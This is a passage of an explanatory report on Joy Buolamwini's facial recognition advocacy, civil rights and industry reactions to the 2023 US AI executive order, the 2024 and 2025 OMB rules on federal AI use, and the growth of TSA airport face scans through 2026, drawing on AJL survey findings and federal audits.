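Civil rights groups mostly agreed with her, and policing was their biggest complaint. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called the order a meaningful step that did too little about discriminatory police use of facial recognition. Seeley George (2023), campaigns director at Fight for the Future, called this a "gaping hole", because the order mainly required agencies to write reports. She wanted a ban on automated decisions in some areas, including the identification of suspects, rather than best practices, because she thought there was no good way to automate them.

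Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected to the instruction to find places where AI could help the police. He told CNBC that officials should first ask whether to use an algorithm at all. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official who had helped write principles for AI, told Boak and O'Brien that police use of AI had been one of the hardest problems inside the government. That may help explain why the order called for a study of policing but set rules for other things. The order would have done little for Robert Williams in any case, since the president doesn't control the Detroit police.

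Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that red-teaming looks for problems after a model is finished, which she compared to whack-a-mole. She preferred methods that anticipate problems, such as breaking down results during development. Buolamwini and Gebru had shown the value of breaking down results by sex and skin type, although they tested finished products.

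NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok, called the executive order an "AI red tape wishlist" that would keep new companies out of the market and leave investments at the mercy of bureaucrats. When Marketplace asked Buolamwini about the phrase, she replied that car companies had once resisted seat belts, licences and traffic lights, none of which had stopped innovation. She added that government exists partly "to do what industry is not incentivized to do".

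The comparison counters the claim that safety rules always stifle innovation, but it doesn't show that these particular rules were good. The investor Nathan Benaich made a narrower criticism, telling CNBC that the amount of computing behind a model is a poor indicator of its safety, and that a threshold might deter newcomers and protect established companies. He was right that the amount of computing is a crude measure, because even a small face recognition system can get someone arrested. NetChoice's wider complaint is harder to reconcile with the order's text, which required reports from developers of the very largest models but did not require anyone to get a licence.

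Conservative critics saw political bias in the anti-discrimination aims. Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that Biden wanted to build critical race theory and diversity policies into "every aspect of AI". Gene Hamilton of America First Legal, a right-leaning legal group, predicted race-based benefits, tax audits and prosecutions, according to the Washington Examiner's *What Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*. Tom Jones of the American Accountability Foundation had accused the administration in August of trying to "rig AI to follow the woke left's rules", and Fox News (2023) repeated his comments after the signing.

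Hamilton's prediction has little support in the text. The civil rights sections repeatedly refer to *unlawful* discrimination, and the section on benefits leaves out agencies' enforcement powers. But there was a real disagreement about whether to consider race when checking software for bias. Biden told OMB to have agencies look for "disparate impacts", meaning worse results for one group even if the software never considers race. Finding them requires comparing results by race, and AJL asked in its letter for companies to collect or infer that information. People who think fairness means ignoring race will object to this, while those who think it depends on results will reply that ignoring race let the bias in face software go unnoticed.

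### Did the meeting shape the order?

There is good evidence that civil rights advocates as a group influenced the order, but much less that Buolamwini influenced it at the meeting. When he signed the order, Biden credited "the help of civil rights leaders here today" for its civil rights provisions. Boak and O'Brien reported significant pressure from labour and civil rights groups, and wrote that Biden had questioned advocates at several gatherings. The San Francisco meeting was presumably one of them. Prabhakar attended that meeting, received AJL's letter in August, and led the office that was to help OMB write its rules.

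The October order doesn't seem to contain a provision that only AJL had requested, which would have been one sign of its influence. The Blueprint is the closest match with Buolamwini's requests, but the Center for American Progress had already asked in April for an order to enforce it. AJL and its allies acknowledged in their August letter that many groups had already asked for binding rules through OMB, and cited the coalition's letter of 13 June. The administration had promised in May to draft OMB rules, and Biden's February order already covered algorithmic discrimination in federal agencies. The October order did nothing about the requests that were more particular to AJL, such as halting the airport scans.

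The other guests could make a similar case. Fei-Fei Li and Rob Reich wanted computing power for academics, and the order started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource within 90 days. Tristan Harris and Oren Etzioni worried about fakes, and the order called for work on labelling them. But a federal task force had already recommended the research resource, and Biden had his own reasons to dislike fake recordings. In *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order*, Jayapal and Markey (2023) likewise praised the administration for "heeding our call" on the Blueprint, less than three weeks after sending their letter. The order was so broad that nearly everyone who had spoken to the White House could find something in it they had asked for.

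The meeting could still have had effects that don't appear in the public record. Hearing about a man's arrest in front of his daughters may have made Biden care more about discrimination, or made his staff less willing to cut a provision. Showing this would require drafts from before and after 20 June, or an official's account of what changed, and neither seems to be public.

Her research probably mattered more than anything she said that afternoon. Buolamwini told Syed that people's eyes used to glaze over when she mentioned algorithmic bias. By October 2023, members of Congress were citing her study to the White House, and even groups that had never worked with AJL were asking for protection against the problem she had measured.

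## Airport face scans and federal AI rules, 2024 to 2026

The October 2023 order did nothing about face scans at airports, which Buolamwini had asked the government to halt. The outcome of her requests is still easiest to see at airports. AJL spent the next two years collecting evidence there, and in 2024 the White House made a specific promise to air travellers.

### How a checkpoint scan works

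At an ordinary checkpoint, a traveller hands over an ID and stands in front of a camera. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, AJL's report on the programme, describe the steps:

1. A TSA officer starts the device, which photographs the traveller.
2. Software turns the photograph into a faceprint, a mathematical description of the face.
3. It compares this faceprint with one made from the picture on the passport or driving licence.
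4. If the two are similar enough, the traveller passes. If not, the traveller may have to try again.

This is a one-to-one check. TSA also offers a one-to-many search, PreCheck Touchless ID, to travellers who sign up. The camera sends the picture to a Customs and Border Protection system, which compares it with government photographs of everyone due to travel through that airport that day.

If a one-to-one check fails to match travellers with their own ID, they are delayed and at worst miss a flight. If it wrongly accepts a match, it lets an impostor through, which does little harm to honest travellers. A false match in a one-to-many search mistakes the traveller for somebody else, and AJL worries about what would happen if TSA ever added a list of suspects to the photographs being searched.

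TSA's policy is that travellers may decline the photograph without losing their place in line, and that the manual check takes no longer. The agency also says it deletes the photographs except in limited cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*. In her testimony to the US Commission on Civil Rights in March 2024, Buolamwini replied that deleting photographs isn't enough if anyone keeps the faceprints, because researchers have reconstructed faces from faceprints.

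In a 2020 privacy assessment, the agency acknowledged a risk that passengers would not know it was photographing them. It considered the risk addressed because there would be signs and passengers have to pose for the camera. But having to pose doesn't tell passengers that they can refuse.

### What travellers told AJL

In the summer of 2023, AJL began asking travellers whether they had received clear information about facial recognition, seen a sign saying they could opt out, or been told that they could. By March 2024, over 90% of respondents had said they received no notice, over 85% that they saw no clear opt-out sign, and over 95% that officers did not ask for their participation.

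Buolamwini added her own observations from Boston and San Francisco. At the Boston airport, the sign banning weapons was red and black on white and stood at the entrance to the line. The sign about face scans was light blue on dark blue, stood behind barriers that hid some of the text, and displayed "biometric identity" more prominently than "facial recognition".

The full report came out in July 2025. AJL had received 864 responses, and it analysed the 420 about TSA checkpoints on trips between 1 March 2024, when TSA considered the programme fully operational, and 2 June 2025. They covered 91 airports:

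- **Notice.** 74% had received no clear information, and 55.5% had seen no opt-out sign. Both figures were better than before March 2024.
- **Consent.** Only four people said an officer had asked for their consent.
- **Opting out.** Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 weren't sure.
- **Not asking.** Of the 174 who didn't ask, 83 didn't know they could, 48 said the scan happened before they had a chance, and 35 were uncomfortable or afraid of the consequences. Only eight gave no such reason.
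- **Treatment.** Of the 192 who described how officers treated them, 130 reported bad treatment and 64 respectful treatment. Two reported both.

Respondents chose to take part, often after hearing about the survey from a group that opposes the scans, so these percentages can't represent all travellers. The bias could raise or lower the figures. People who had a bad experience have more reason to fill in a form, which would inflate the figures on rudeness. But more than half of the respondents had asked to opt out, so they probably knew more about their rights than most passengers, and other passengers may be even less likely to notice a sign.

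The survey is better evidence of what happens at checkpoints than of how often it happens. Twenty-three people said officers had given them false information, for instance that the scan was mandatory or that the police would be called. Practice also varied within a single airport. In March 2025, one traveller at Las Vegas asked to opt out and the officer agreed at once. Another that month described an officer who closed the lane, left for five minutes, and then spent five more examining the documents.

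Others have misreported the figures. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) gave 74% as the share who didn't know they could opt out. In the report, 74% is the share who received no clear information, and only 95 people, or 23%, said they hadn't known they could opt out. A travel guide later credited the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, with a finding that officers tell only 1% of passengers about opting out. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (Van der Velde, 2026) traced that figure to a survey by an advocacy group, evidently AJL.

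Marketplace reported in its coverage of the survey that TSA still said travellers could decline. The agency identified only 97 complaints about facial recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, although it receives about 2,000 reports of all kinds every day. AJL blames the low number on a complaints system that has no category for facial recognition. The simpler explanation that most passengers don't mind the scan is also plausible, and the survey can't show which is right because its respondents were volunteers.

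### Why AJL wanted more than an accuracy figure

TSA had published an overall accuracy figure. Buolamwini asked for error rates by race, gender, age, skin colour and combinations of these, for each airport and month, and for an independent auditor to check them. She was worried, as in *Gender Shades*, that an average can hide higher error rates for some groups.

Her main example was the algorithm then at the top of NIST's public rankings. It falsely matched West African women aged 65 and over more than 3,000 times as often as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. The women's rate was 15 times the average, so the average must have been about 200 times the men's rate. Most of the 3,000-fold gap therefore comes from how rarely the software falsely matched the men. A 15-fold gap is still large, and an overall score would not reveal it.

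TSA's own software seems to be much more even across demographic groups. The AJL report quotes figures from *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency. The highest false match rate for any group was 5.36 times the lowest. The software failed to match West African travellers with their own ID 0.21% of the time, which is 1.09 times the average, or fewer than two extra failures in every 10,000 scans.

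Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports another favourable review. Lighting, hurry and old ID photographs could still make results worse at a real checkpoint than in a test, which is a good reason to publish checkpoint results by airport. But on these numbers, bias is a weaker objection to TSA's one-to-one checks than it was to the products Buolamwini tested in 2017.

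Her case against the programme therefore rests mostly on surveillance. She told the commission that a government with accurate software could single people out for their religion or for going near an abortion clinic. She also described Melanie Otis, a woman with vision loss who nearly lost her home after footage from cameras bought with federal housing money appeared to show that she had lent her entry fob to someone. The visitor was a friend bringing groceries. Otis's trouble came from the use of facial recognition to enforce a petty rule, so a more accurate camera would not have helped her.

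American courts protect people from searches where they have an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. The 2025 report also argues that if millions of travellers get used to face scans, people may come to expect less privacy, and courts may then protect less of it in other places. This is a prediction about judges, and one could reply that decades of X-raying bags at airports haven't made it normal to X-ray them in the street. Still, the programme grew from 16 airports when a group of senators complained in 2023 to more than 250 by May 2025.

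TSA argues that automated checks improve security and reduce bottlenecks. In November 2024, twelve senators from both parties wrote that the agency had given Congress no evidence that it needed facial recognition to catch false documents, shorten waits or stop terrorists.

### The rules of March 2024

OMB issued its AI rules for federal agencies on 28 March 2024, twenty days after Buolamwini's testimony. It had published a draft in November 2023, so the testimony probably came too late to change much. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) set the strictest requirements for "rights-impacting" AI, meaning any system whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to important services, including transportation.

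The memorandum also listed uses that agencies had to presume were rights-impacting, including biometric identification by law enforcement, one-to-many identification in public places, tenant screening, hiring, and copying a person's face or voice without consent. The list did not name one-to-one checks at airports, though they could fall under the general definition.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet the minimum requirements or stop using the system. They had to assess its likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, have someone independent of its developers review it, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, consult the people affected, and let people opt out and deal with a human instead.

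There were several ways around these duties:

- An agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use didn't really affect rights or safety.
- The officer could waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
- The officer could waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair, or if offering it would cause the agency undue hardship.
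- OMB could give an agency up to a year longer to comply.

Agencies generally had to publish a summary of each decision and waiver, with the reasons for it. They had to offer the opt-out only "where practicable", and did not have to offer it for systems used solely against fraud or in criminal investigations.

The White House announcement promised that air travellers would be able to refuse TSA's face scans without delay or losing their place in line, according to DataGuidance. TSA's policy already let people refuse, so the main change was that a White House rule now backed that policy. The rule also required the opt-out to be "prominent, readily available, and accessible", a standard that a sign hidden behind a barrier would not meet.

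Buolamwini had asked the administration in June 2023 to make the Blueprint binding through OMB. The memorandum only encouraged agencies to draw on the Blueprint for additional practices, but it made much of the Blueprint's content mandatory. The table shows these requirements and what happened to them a year later.

| Blueprint protection | March 2024 memorandum | April 2025 replacement |
|---|---|---|
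| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review, monitoring | Largely kept |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Test for gaps between groups and reduce harmful ones | No required test for gaps; assess effects on civil rights |
| Data privacy | Little; agencies encouraged to check consent when buying biometric systems | Assess effects on privacy |
| Notice and explanation | Tell people about the system and about adverse decisions | General duty to notify dropped; public list of AI uses kept |
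| Human alternatives | Opt-out where practicable; human review and possible remedy | General opt-out dropped; human review and appeal kept |

The requirements applied only to federal agencies, and the memorandum gave the public no new legal rights. If an officer refused to let a traveller opt out, the traveller could complain but could not sue under the memorandum. The ACLU welcomed the broad definition of rights-impacting AI and called on policymakers to fill the remaining gaps.

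### The revocation and the new rules

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, seven weeks after the agencies' deadline. The OMB memorandum was a separate document and stayed in effect at first. In March, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) asked the new administration to preserve the memorandum's main safeguards.

On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced the 2024 requirements, which had been in full force for only about four months. The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), directed agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster.

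The replacement kept more of the earlier requirements than its tone suggests. Agencies still had to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, let people appeal, and stop using systems that didn't comply. They had a new deadline of one year. Biometric identification by law enforcement and one-to-many identification in public places stayed on the list of presumed high-impact uses. The replacement dropped tenant screening and the copying of faces or voices without consent from the list, though agencies could still decide that a particular use met the general definition of high-impact AI.

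It dropped the two protections that mattered most to AJL, the general right to opt out and the required tests for differences between groups. A choice about taking part remained only in the rules for pilots. An agency could exempt a small, temporary pilot from the minimum practices if, where possible, people could choose whether to take part and had enough notice to decide. TSA had originally called its face scans a pilot, but a programme at more than 250 airports was very unlikely to qualify as small.

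TSA's opt-out policy did not depend on the memorandum, and it remained in place. But in February 2025, DHS removed from its website a directive that governed facial recognition across the department, and did not clarify whether the directive still applied.

In *Comply to Fly?* that July, Buolamwini and her co-authors again called for a halt to the airport programme, which no statute limited, so that the public could debate it first. The oversight board's staff had recommended keeping the scans voluntary and improving public notices, data handling and safeguards against misuse, among other changes. AJL's survey makes a strong case for better signs and better-trained officers, but the case for a halt depends more on how much one fears later surveillance.

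The White House has since shifted its attention to the most powerful models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

### Airports and Congress in late 2026

Travellers can still refuse the scan, almost certainly without serious consequences, according to Miller (2026) in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*. But the programme keeps growing. By van der Velde's count, Touchless ID had reached 65 airports by November, and the ordinary checkpoint cameras were at hundreds. Liang (2026) reported in September, in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, that TSA was also introducing automated gates that use biometrics.

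Campaigners want Congress to put the right to refuse airport face scans into law. In May 2024, a coalition letter published by EPIC (2024) cited Buolamwini's testimony and included AJL's photograph of the obscured sign in Boston. Fight for the Future's *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports* now uses AJL's 2025 figures to support the Travel Privacy Protection Act, which would protect the opt-out. The bill has bipartisan support but has faced heavy industry lobbying, according to the same group's *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025). It was still in committee in September 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026).

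That month the DHS inspector general published a summary of an audit of TSA's facial recognition. Cope and Ladun (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* that the audit found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passengers' data, but that the detailed findings are classified. Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* that one contractor could have extracted images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. Buolamwini had asked TSA in March 2024 which outside companies had had access to travellers' data. If the weakness already existed then, the agency could not have given her a reliable answer.
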